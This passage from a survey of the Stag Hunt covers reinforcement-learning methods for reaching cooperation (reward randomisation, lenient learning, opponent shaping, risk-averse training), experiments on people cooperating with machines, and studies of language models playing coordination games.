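Their mathematical model suggests another explanation. A learner in the model increases its preference for an action at a rate equal to the action's probability times how far the action's payoff exceeds the learner's average payoff. Costly gifts lower that average so much that Stag and Hare without a gift both have payoffs well above it, and the one the learner plays more frequently is reinforced more often.

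Suppose each learner in the medium-risk game chooses Stag without a gift 40% of the time and each of the other three options 20% of the time. Stag then earns 2.2 points less than Hare, but the preference for Stag rises faster, at a rate of 1.25 compared with 1.06 for Hare. The effect fades as the learners stop giving gifts, so it can only help pairs already leaning towards Stag. DQN agents learn differently, but their results may have a similar cause. With gifts, they reached joint Stag about a fifth of the time at all three levels of risk, possibly because the 10-point gifts obscured the differences between the games.

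### Practising on games with different payoffs

A learner that rarely finds joint Stag in one game may find it easily in another. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, built a training method on this idea. They first show how poor the odds are for ordinary policy gradient. If each learner's initial probability of choosing Stag is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of reaching joint Stag is at most

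1 − (p*)².

Two learners that both start below p* push each other towards Hare, which limits how often learners can reach joint Stag. The limit is 23% for the game with g = −6. Tang and colleagues also trained agents on games with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and values of g from −5 down to −100. Joint Stag was rare and became rarer as g fell. At g = −100, the limit is about 2%.

Reward randomisation avoids the problem by training pairs of agents on many games with randomly drawn payoffs. The developer then tests every trained pair on the original game and keeps the best one. That pair is trained further on the original payoffs, because behaviour that was stable under the random payoffs may not be stable under the original ones.

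Tang and colleagues prove that agents trained on N random games learn joint Stag in at least one of them with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, however risky the original game is. That risk doesn't matter because "always choose Stag" is the same behaviour whatever payoffs the agents learned it under. In a quarter of random payoff tables, Stag is better whatever the partner does. In another quarter, the best reply is to match the partner, and by symmetry half the pairs end at Stag. Agents therefore reach joint Stag in 37.5% of random games, slightly less than the 40% in the theorem, but ten games are still enough to find it about 99% of the time.

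The method also worked in games with many steps. One closely resembled Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid Stag Hunt. In it, two agents each earned 5 points for catching a monster together, lost 2 for meeting it alone, and earned 2 for eating an apple. Tang and colleagues varied these three numbers. When apples earned nothing and meeting the monster alone carried no penalty, some pairs learned to stand together and wait for it. After further training on the original rewards, agents learned to meet first and then walk towards the monster together, which was faster than waiting. Training with a shared reward did worse, as did several standard exploration methods.

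Sharing rewards wasn't always the best way to find cooperation. In a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones, including each other. Two players can trap prey more easily if they stay close together, but the larger one can then eat the smaller. In the version without a penalty for losing mass, Tang and colleagues got their best starting pair by removing the reward for eating the partner and leaving both agents selfish. This pair scored 6.0 on the original game, while a pair that also shared rewards scored 5.1. Further training raised the selfish pair's score to 8.9, compared with 3.3 for the best of a population of agents trained only on the original rewards.

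Reward randomisation suits developers who can run the game many times in a simulator and control both agents. It can't help an agent that has to learn alongside a stranger's agent in the real environment.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changes the goal more directly. Agents play 20 rounds of a Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = m = 3 and g = 0, and their objective is to establish a lasting convention. At some point they must both choose Stag twice in a row, and then match each other in every remaining round. Earlier failed attempts don't count against them, so there is no penalty for hunting Stag alone early on, whereas under the ordinary payoffs an agent gives up 3 points each time it does so.

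### Forgiving a partner's early mistakes

Developers can also keep the rewards the same and change how much a learner adjusts when a reward is lower than expected. This addresses the problem that a partner's exploration makes Stag look worse than it is, which *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes as a case of relative overgeneralisation.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which came up earlier, has one learning rate for good surprises and a smaller one for bad surprises. Let r be the smaller rate divided by the larger. When Hare is safe, Stag's estimate settles above Hare's if

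p(h − m) > r(1 − p)(m − g).

This is the ordinary condition for choosing Stag with the possible loss multiplied by r. In the game with g = −6, setting r to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.875 to about 0.41, so the learner learns to prefer Stag even against a partner that acts at random.

However, a hysteretic learner never stops being optimistic. If its partner settles into choosing Stag 60% of the time, it keeps choosing Stag and averages −1.2, as the prosocial agent did. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that hysteretic learners also tend to drift towards poor behaviour when the rewards themselves are random and misleading.

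Lenient learning deals with this by making the optimism temporary. The learner always learns from good surprises, but it learns from a bad one only with probability

e^(−K × T),

where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls each time the learner updates that action. With K × T = 3, the learner takes in only 5% of bad results. Once T has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, it takes in 74%. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each action in each situation has its own temperature, so a learner can be realistic about familiar choices and still forgiving about new ones. According to the same introduction, this can make lenient learning more effective than the hysteretic method.

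Lenient learners still need reliable partners eventually. As the temperature falls, a learner's estimate of Stag's payoff approaches the true average, and in the medium-risk game the learner will abandon Stag if its partner chooses Stag less than 87.5% of the time. Leniency gives both learners time to become reliable before their estimates fully reflect how often the other chooses Stag.

Making learners change more slowly doesn't have the same effect. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied learners that estimate new values over a batch of rounds and then move only part of the way towards them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where both grim trigger and constant defection were equilibria, smaller steps made grim trigger more likely for some payoffs and constant defection more likely for others. The result depended on the gap in value between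 the best action and its alternative in each equilibrium. Smaller steps strengthened whichever equilibrium these gaps already favoured, so they are not a general remedy for learners that end up at Hare.

### Influencing how the partner learns

In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its actions now will change what its partner learns to do later. In a Stag Hunt, the agent can benefit from choosing Stag at a loss for a while, because its partner will learn that hunting together earns a higher reward.

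The first well-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), appeared in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its behaviour will affect its partner's next update and accounts for that effect in its own update. Two LOLA agents could learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But LOLA requires knowledge of the partner's learning rule, and its calculations are noisy and cover only the partner's next update.

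Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) avoided these limits in 2022 by letting the shaping agent learn from experience. The two agents play several episodes in a row, and the partner updates its behaviour after each one. The shaper updates only after the whole series, using its total reward, so it can learn that an early sacrifice improved the later episodes. M-FOS needed one agent to play the game and a second to steer the first. A later method, SHAPER, combined them in a single network with a memory that lasts from one episode to the next.

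Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models by writing the memory into the prompt as a running count of past outcomes. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune pairs of small language models on a repeated Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, which gives p* = 0.5. When both models were ordinary learners, nine of ten runs ended in joint Hare. When one was a shaper, all five runs ended in joint Stag, and both models averaged 3.96 points per round.

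Shaping can also exploit a partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method produced a shaper that earned 3.96 per round while its partner earned 0.10, far less than the 1 each player would get from joint defection. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. A selfish shaper helps its partner in a Stag Hunt only because joint Stag is also best for the shaper.

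Changing the shaper's reward can make it cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without making it easy to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for joint cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its other payoffs at 4, 1 and 0. Every run then reached joint cooperation. These payoffs give the shaper a Stag Hunt. Joint cooperation gives it the highest payoff, but mutual defection is still better for it than being exploited, so it has a reason to cooperate only if its partner does. An agent rewarded with the sum of both payoffs has no reason to make its cooperation conditional, which is why its partner could exploit it.

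A simpler method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, can handle more than two agents and complicated environments. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains how it adjusts ordinary policy-gradient training. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. The method adds to the agent's own advantage a term proportional to

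(the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting more) × (the partner's advantage now).

This term favours actions that benefit the partner when the agent has recently done better than it expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The agent therefore learns something like reciprocity without having to model the partner's learning rule in detail.

All these methods depend on a partner that is still learning. If the partner's behaviour is fixed, a shaper can only choose the best response to it.

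### Preparing for unfamiliar partners

An agent that has learned to always choose Stag may do well with its training partner but badly with anyone else. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, stag-hunting pairs did badly when a partner misbehaved.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, therefore train agents to be cautious about their partners. During training, each agent plays against an imaginary version of its partner that tries to lower the agent's reward but pays a penalty for straying from the real partner's behaviour. The agent tries to maximise

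the lowest value, over all imaginary partners, of [average reward + (1/τ) × distance from the real partner].

A higher τ reduces the penalty on the imaginary partner for straying, so the agent prepares for worse behaviour. The penalty keeps the partner plausible and makes training more stable than it would be against an unrestricted adversary.

Qu and colleagues prove that this caution makes agents contribute more in some games, although risk aversion raises p* in a Stag Hunt and so makes cooperation harder there. In one of their examples, two agents each earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. In the selfish equilibria, one agent works and earns 0.6 while the other does nothing and earns 1. The idle agent gets nothing if its partner stops working, whereas an agent that works earns 0.6 whatever its partner does. Working is therefore both the cooperative action and the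 safe one, so cautious agents choose it more often.

In the Stag Hunt, Hare is the safe action, so the same caution works against cooperation. Qu and colleagues' theorem on free-riding covers this game but doesn't guarantee that cautious agents will reach joint Stag. With g = −6, we can describe Stag as carrying a private penalty of 7, with a shared reward of 9 if both players choose it and 1 otherwise. The theorem shows that enough caution rules out equilibria in which one agent bears much more of the penalty than the other. It doesn't rule out joint Hare, because neither agent incurs a penalty there.

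The method performed well in tasks where free-riding was the main problem. In a simplified version of Overcooked, agents shared rewards for moving onions into a pot but were penalized individually for each step they took. In all 30 runs with a standard policy-gradient method, one agent learned to leave most of the work to the other. When Qu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, sometimes two idle agents were paired and achieved little. Cautious agents both contributed, earned more reward, and did about as well with new partners as with the ones they had trained with.

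In a game of tag, cautious chasers performed slightly worse in training but did better with new teammates and against a new runner. Warehouse robots trained in groups of four delivered more goods in groups of ten if they had trained with caution. Caution also raised the joint accuracy of pairs of language models debating maths problems by 2 to 14 percentage points.

Before this, the usual way to prepare agents for strangers was to train them with a varied population of partners. Assembling that population takes a lot of computing and often relies on knowledge of the task. Qu and colleagues found that one such method, fictitious co-play, needed much more computing than theirs in the simplified Overcooked and still performed worse.

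*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also reports that, in nearly all pairings in Overcooked, risk-averse agents earned at least as much as unfamiliar partners trained by other methods. Moderately cautious agents earned two to three times as much as one type of partner. These results compare the rewards of the two agents in each pair, so they don't measure how well the agents did together.

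Training with varied partners helps in the Stag Hunt because the agent can learn to choose Stag with some partners and Hare with others. Tang and colleagues trained an agent with the varied partners that reward randomisation had produced. In the monster game, it caught the monster jointly about 21 times per episode with an unfamiliar partner that tended to hunt jointly, and about 3 times with one that only ate apples. With the apple eater, it switched to eating apples and met the monster alone only about twice.

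The agent also adjusted when its partner changed halfway through an episode of Agar.io. When a competitive partner became cooperative, the agent scored 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for an agent that always cooperated and 1.1 for one that always competed. When a cooperative partner became competitive, the agent scored 0.7, close to the competitive agent's 0.8 and well above the cooperative agent's −0.2.

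Adapting to a partner requires enough rounds to learn how the partner plays. Suppose 60% of unfamiliar partners always choose Stag and the rest always choose Hare, in the game with g = −6. An agent that always chooses Stag averages −1.2 points per round, and one that always chooses Hare earns 1. An agent that tries Stag once and then copies its partner loses 7 points, relative to always choosing Hare, with each hare hunter it meets, but gains 1 point per round with each stag hunter. On average, it earns more than the agent that always chooses Hare if it plays at least five rounds with each partner. In a one-round game, it cannot learn about the partner before choosing, and Hare is the better choice.

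## What happens when people and machines play together?

People choose Stag with a machine almost as often as with another person, at least when they play once and the risk is moderate. In two experiments, a machine partner lowered the rate by about six percentage points. People treat machines noticeably worse in games where they can take advantage of a partner's cooperation. They also soon stop cooperating with a machine that has learned to defect.

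### Playing once

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, recruited 205 people online to play one round of a Stag Hunt. Players earned 100 points each if both chose Stag. A player who chose Hare earned 50 whatever the partner did, and one who chose Stag alone earned nothing, so p* was 0.5. About half the participants played with another person. The rest played with an agent that the experimenters described as an AI being developed to reason like a human. The agent repeated choices that people had made in the same game.

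With a human partner, 86% of people chose Stag, compared with 80% with the machine, a difference that was not statistically significant. Expectations were also similar, with 78% predicting that a human partner would choose Stag and 79% predicting that the machine would. Among those who predicted Stag, 98% chose it themselves with a person and 91% with the machine. Karpus and colleagues attribute this gap to people being less confident in their predictions about the machine. That makes sense, because someone who is only just over 50% sure that her partner will choose Stag gains almost nothing on average by choosing it herself.

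A much larger experiment found the same six-point gap, this time statistically significant. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) used a Stag Hunt with h = 8, c = 5, m = 4 and g = 1, so p* was again 0.5. Each of 1,936 people made one choice in case their human partner decided personally and another in case ChatGPT decided for the partner. They chose Stag 76% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second.

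ChatGPT chose Stag every time, so the 30% who chose Hare against it each gave up 3 points. People also let ChatGPT choose for them less often in the Stag Hunt than in any other game. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people didn't want to risk ChatGPT choosing Hare. When people didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as if they faced a person.

The two experiments give conflicting evidence about the cause. Dvorak's participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, while Karpus's expected the same from both. The descriptions of the machine may explain this, since only Karpus's participants heard that it was being built to reason like a human. Dvorak's participants also had to give answers for both kinds of partner, which may have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

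Cox, Karam and Murphy compared one-shot games, including a Stag Hunt, with and without a human counterpart. Cooperation was slightly lower without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people chose Stag mainly out of concern for their partner, removing the partner should have lowered cooperation much more.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Karpus and colleagues included the Stag Hunt to test one explanation for their findings in other games. In Chicken, players got 70 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got 20. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

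| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the machine to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People cooperated significantly less with the machine only where they could gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. The gap was largest for second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Karpus and colleagues call this pattern "algorithm exploitation" because people expected the machine to cooperate and took advantage of it.

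Wanting to beat the machine, the alternative explanation, can't be the main reason for people's behaviour in the other games, because few people chose to beat it in the Stag Hunt when doing so meant earning less. A player who chooses Hare against a stag hunter finishes ahead by 50 points to 0, but she would have earned 100 points by choosing Stag.

People also said they felt less guilty about exploiting a machine. In another game, the partner took a risk for the participant's benefit without being able to gain from it, and the participant then decided whether to share the proceeds. 43% of participants shared with a human partner, compared with 22% with a machine.

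Exploitation seems to depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reported on 600 people in Japan who played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with translated versions of the same instructions. These participants cooperated as much with machines as with people, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The American results came from the earlier experiments.

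The Japanese participants did not play the Stag Hunt, but we might expect little difference between the countries in that game, since Americans chose Stag with machines about as often as with people. The experiments in Japan took place in the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so attitudes in both countries may have changed.

### Hunting with five kinds of program

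People who play with a machine repeatedly can learn how it behaves instead of relying on their general beliefs about machines. In *Social contracts and human–computer interaction with simulated adapting agents* (2013), Craig, Asher and colleagues had 40 students hunt on a five-by-five grid with five computer agents, for 50 games each. One agent always hunted the stag, one always hunted hares, and one chose at random. Another used win-stay-lose-shift, repeating its choice after a success and switching after a failure. The fifth was a reinforcement learner that started with no preference.

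Players earned 4 points each for catching the stag together and 1 point for catching a hare. The game ended with the first catch, so if both players went for hares, only the faster one scored. If each is faster half the time, m is 0.5 and p* is about 0.14, so going for the stag was a good choice even against a partner who cooperated only occasionally.

The students scored highest with the agent that always hunted the stag and next highest with win-stay-lose-shift. They scored lowest with the hare hunter, which made cooperation impossible. They did no better with the learner than with the random agent.

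The students' results with the learner also varied widely. About half ended up catching almost only stags or almost only hares, while the rest caught a mixture. Several who had hunted stags with other agents mostly caught hares with the learner. Similar groups of people also drift towards opposite outcomes.

The way Craig and colleagues set up the learner may have contributed. It recorded a penalty of 4 points if the person caught a hare while the learner was hunting the stag, and a penalty of 1 if it lost a race for a hare. Including these penalties in its rewards gives roughly h = 4, c = 1, m = 0 and g = −4, which raises p* to 0.57. The learner was therefore learning a much riskier game than the person was playing, even though they shared a board.

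Students appear to have noticed that they could influence the learner. In the games they lost, they took less direct routes with it than with other agents. They were also first to reach the stag in 36% of successful hunts. Craig and colleagues suggest the students were trying to guide it. None of the students played with a person, so the experiment can't establish the paper's other conclusion, that adaptive agents behave like human opponents.

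### Facing a learner trained on human behaviour

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a partner being a machine from the effect of how the partner behaves. They had 1,847 people each play ten matches of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma online. Each player got 90 if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 120 and the other player got nothing.

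Some people played with each other. Others played with an imitator, a program that copied the choices of a randomly drawn person from the human matches. The rest played with an optimiser, a reinforcement learner that had trained against the imitator to maximise its own payoff. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

If players again choose between grim trigger and constant defection, the threshold is p* = 40 / (50L − 40), where L is the average number of rounds. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match, excluding their first three matches.

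| Chance of another round | p* | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimiser | Optimiser's own first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 41% | 26% | 10% | Always defected |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53% | 31% | 8% | Always defected |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77% | 65% | 57% | Always cooperated |

The imitator behaved like a person, yet people cooperated with it 11 to 23 percentage points less than with other people. The gap was larger than the six points in the Stag Hunt, which fits the idea that people hold back more when they can gain from exploiting a machine. The difference might also reflect experience gained over several matches, because the gap widened over time.

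The optimiser cooperated on its first move only in the game where grim trigger was risk-dominant. People adapted quickly when it defected. More than half cooperated in the first round of their first match with it, but far fewer did in the second match, and almost nobody did by the tenth.

A person and the optimiser each scored lower together than two people did. With a 0.55 chance of another round, two people averaged 61 points each per round, while a person playing with the optimiser averaged 37 and the optimiser averaged 45. The optimiser would have scored slightly higher by behaving like a person, since the imitator averaged 47.

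In the easiest game, the optimiser cooperated and people took advantage of it. People averaged 87 points per round and the optimiser averaged 56. The two players' payoffs differ only when one defects alone, and then by 120 points, so the 31-point gap means people defected against a cooperating optimiser in at least a quarter of rounds. The imitator did better than the optimiser here too, with 63 points.

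A likely reason for the optimiser's disappointing results is that it had learned from records of people playing with people. Participants behaved differently once they knew they faced an algorithm. Developers who train an agent on human data face the same problem if the people in the data didn't think they were dealing with a machine.

### Saying what it is and what it will do

People might not react this way if they didn't know they were playing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. Each of 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a learning program called S++, and half of them received false information about which it was.

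People cooperated more with the program than with other people, but only if they thought it was human. Telling them it was a program lowered their cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated the program's advantage. The experimenters told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the program like a human, but this made no difference.

People's distrust can also make a learning program less cooperative, even if it started out cooperative. S++ has an aspiration level, its expected payoff, which starts at the payoff for joint cooperation. When S++ earns less than this, the level falls and S++ becomes less likely to attempt joint cooperation. The level fell further when people knew they were playing with a program.

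Letting the machine send messages helps more. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) studied S#, a version of S++ that can send and respond to messages, in five repeated games. Its pre-programmed messages roughly doubled the rate of joint cooperation with people, to about the level achieved by pairs of people. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# without messages often failed to establish cooperation with people but did much better with copies of itself.

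Karpus and colleagues think the S# results depended on people believing that their partner was human. More recent evidence suggests that conversation can increase cooperation without deception. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with 234 people, most of whom knew they were playing with GPT-5.2. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before each match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point.

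The payoffs were 30 for joint cooperation, 17 for joint defection, 37 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, with a 0.8 chance of another round. For grim trigger against constant defection, p* is therefore 17/62, or about 0.27. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of its matches, with or without a chat, which was often enough to make cooperation worthwhile in every version. But without a chat, only 50% to 65% of people cooperated in the first round. They were slow to learn how often GPT-5.2 cooperated, perhaps because each match began with a new copy of the model that had no memory of earlier matches.

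People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was only borderline significant. Anwar and Georgalos did not test pairs of people without chat, so they can't say whether people would favour a human partner when neither can send messages.

### Advice from a machine, and bots in groups

A machine can also influence a Stag Hunt without playing. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) gave people advice written by earlier players or by a chatbot. According to the supplement to the paper's 2024 version, players earned 100 each if both chose Stag, 50 for choosing Hare and 0 for choosing Stag alone, as in Karpus's experiment.

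Advice raised the probability of choosing Stag by 14%, and people cooperated more after advice from a human than from a chatbot. Human advice referred more to social norms, while the chatbot's advice focused on risk and strategy. This emphasis on risk may have reminded people of what they could lose. But at least some participants chose their own adviser, so those who preferred a human may already have been more inclined to cooperate.

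Advice can work by changing what people expect of their partner. *AI Advice and Cooperation* describes a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which a chatbot was biased towards one action. The chatbot shifted people's choices and their beliefs about others in that direction, even when they knew about the bias. A change in beliefs could matter more in a Stag Hunt, where the best choice depends on what a player expects their partner to do.

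Bots can also help people cooperate with each other. Karpus and colleagues cite 2017 work by Shirado and Christakis as evidence that a few bots can help groups of people coordinate. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a later experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a game where each could contribute to a shared benefit. Some networks included bots that influenced who was connected to whom. With these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

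The same approach might work in a Stag Hunt. Suppose 60% of a group chooses Stag in a game with p* = 0.75. Under random pairing, Stag has a lower expected payoff than Hare. If bots rearrange the links so that stag hunters meet each other 80% of the time, Stag has the higher expected payoff for them, even though nobody has become more trusting.

Knowing that a member is a machine may also matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the group's behaviour predicted people's cooperation, while labelling one member as human or AI did not. Participants saw only anonymous totals, so they couldn't single out the machine.

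### What a designer should want

A designer who wants a person to choose Stag needs a machine that chooses Stag with a probability above p*, and the person needs to know that it does. In the medium-risk game (g = −6, p* = 0.875), a machine that chooses Stag 95% of the time is reliable enough. But a person who thinks it is only 80% reliable expects 0.4 from Stag, compared with 1 from Hare, and will choose Hare.

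She could learn from watching it. Suppose she estimates its reliability as

(Stag choices seen + 1) / (rounds seen + 2),

which starts at 50%. She then needs to see seven Stag choices in a row before her estimate passes 87.5%. If the machine chooses Hare even once, perhaps because it is still exploring, she needs to see 14 Stag choices instead. In the low-risk game, where p* is 0.75, three in a row are enough. In the games used by Karpus and Dvorak, one is.

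A machine that is still learning may give up on Stag before a cautious person comes to trust it. The Q-learner described earlier came to prefer Hare after its partner chose Hare twice in a row, when such a person would still need five more rounds to trust it. She would then see it switch to Hare and conclude that she had been right to wait.

The designer could stop the machine from learning during these early rounds, but the machine would lose points while it chose Stag alone. Over seven rounds, it would earn 49 points less than by choosing Hare. Joint Stag would then earn it only 1 point more per round than joint Hare, so it would need 49 rounds to recover the loss. In the low-risk game, it would lose 9 points over three rounds and recover them in nine.

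It would be easier to just tell people what the machine will do, but that only works if they believe it. As explained earlier, the machine's promise is more credible when Hare is a safe option. The experiments with S# and GPT-5.2 suggest that people respond to a machine's messages, but those experiments didn't use a Stag Hunt in which Hare is safe.

Researchers have tested the benefit of a reliable partner only in easy Stag Hunts. Craig's students mostly hunted stags with the agent that always did so, but the threshold p* in that game was about 0.14. None of the Stag Hunts in this section had a threshold above 0.5, although learners settle on Hare more often in riskier games and people would need more evidence to trust them there.

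The best evidence that people stop trying to cooperate with an uncooperative learner comes from Blonski's repeated dilemma, where cooperation with the defecting optimiser nearly disappeared within ten matches. It is less clear whether the experience makes people cooperate less with other machines. Craig's students met the five agents in random order, and the order made no significant difference to their behaviour, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

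## Do language models play like people or like reinforcement learners?

Language models have something in common with both people and reinforcement learners. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers and adjust it further using human preferences or reinforcement learning. During a game, though, its parameters normally stay fixed. It reads the rules and payoffs, as people do in a laboratory, and can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt (the text it receives as input).

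A language model therefore doesn't have to learn the payoffs while its partner acts at random. Learning that way leads many reinforcement learners to choose Hare. Some language models choose Stag more often than people do in similar games, but others fail to coordinate even in easy games. Small changes in wording can determine whether models cooperate, so no single figure describes how often they do.

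### Two players and two letters

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models each play ten rounds with a copy of itself. Their Stag Hunt had h = 5, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, so the basin of Stag was 0.667. The prompts gave the payoffs but not the game's name, and labelled Stag "A" and Hare "B". The researchers also presented the game in six settings, such as business and international relations.

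Without messages, the models chose Stag 70.6% of the time, whereas 96% of people eventually did in an experiment with the same basin. But the results for individual models suggest that caution isn't the main reason for the difference. The table shows how often each model chose A in three of the games, and in the Stag Hunt when players could exchange a one-sentence message before each round.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Harmony | Stag Hunt with messages |
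|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 48% | 50% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 57% | 53% | 86% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 91% | 93% | 92% |

In Harmony, A earns more points whatever the partner does, but Qwen mostly alternated between A and B, so it chose B half the time. In the Stag Hunt without messages, 88% of Qwen players and 66% of Granite players switched actions after every round. Two players who alternate in step average 3 points per round, when they could earn 5 by always choosing Stag. Lorè and colleagues suggest these models may tend to avoid repeating the action they have just written.

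Falcon and Gemma seem to play more like people than like reinforcement learners, and both cooperated more often in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the cooperative action was always labelled A, so a preference for that letter could account for some of their Stag choices. Swapping the labels would have tested this.

Messages raised the overall rate of Stag to 89.1%, almost entirely because Qwen and Granite stopped alternating. The meaning of the messages was only part of the reason. The researchers replayed Qwen's decisions from all four games and replaced the partner's message with unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue." Compared with no message, the real message reduced Qwen's expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points, and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. But when the unrelated text appeared as a message from the partner, switching increased by 8.2 points.

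### Playing with an assigned personality

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used the same payoffs with LLaMA-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Each player's prompt described one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. When playing in pairs, the players chose Stag 52.7% of the time on average.

That average depends heavily on the assigned personalities. "Feeling" types chose Stag significantly more often than "Thinking" types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Feeling types cooperated 76% of the time, Thinking types 22%, and players without a personality 7%. Qiu didn't test the Stag Hunt without personalities, so we can't tell how often the model would have chosen Stag by default.

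Qiu also placed 50 players on networks where most had about four neighbours. Cooperation ranged from 51.3% to 59.3%, but the payoffs imply that these are the percentages of pairs in which both players chose Stag. On the regular network, which had the highest rate, about 76% of individual choices must have been Stag, compared with 52.7% for isolated pairs.

One likely reason is that each player's prompt included how often its neighbours had cooperated. Removing this information in the Prisoner's Dilemma cut cooperation on the regular network from 48% to 24%. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt was also lower on networks with more random links, whereas people in the earlier network experiment chose Stag about equally often on every network.

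### Four players and one word

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a harder version with four players. Each player earned 10 if all four chose Stag, but if anyone chose Hare, the players who chose Stag earned nothing. Choosing Hare always earned 3.

A player should choose Stag if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will, which gives a basin of 0.7. But if the others choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to choose Stag for that chance to reach 30% (0.67³ ≈ 0.3). Measured by each partner's probability of choosing Stag, the basin is only about 0.33, roughly half that of the two-player game above.

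Groups of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 had a cooperation rate of 0%. When each player could send one word before choosing, the rate rose to 96.7%. In groups with two models from each of two families, the rate rose from 52.2% without messages to 100% with them. The most common word in cooperative rounds was "stag".

The two versions also differed in their instructions, though both described Hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome". Without messages, the prompt instructed the models to analyse "the risk of coordination failure". With messages, it instructed them to pick a word that would help them coordinate, and then to consider whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the instructions.

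*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave models cooperative or selfish personalities, and its results suggest that structured communication can interfere with coordination in the Stag Hunt, particularly when the players' incentives are misaligned.

### How much the wording matters

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same four-player game with one-word messages. It varied which messages each player could see and whether the prompt mentioned any limits. The table shows how often players chose Stag.

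| Messages each player could see | Prompt described what players could see | Prompt didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 82% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 35% | 100% |
| Only a central player's (the central player saw all) | 24% | 88% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation collapsed because the models treated players whose messages they couldn't see as a risk, not because they lacked information. The second column supports this, since players with few messages still nearly always chose Stag.

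But the prompts also differed in other ways. Those in the first column included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", while those in the second left out the number of players. Even when everyone could see every message, the rate of Stag differed by 18 percentage points between the two columns. The leading question may therefore explain part of the collapse.

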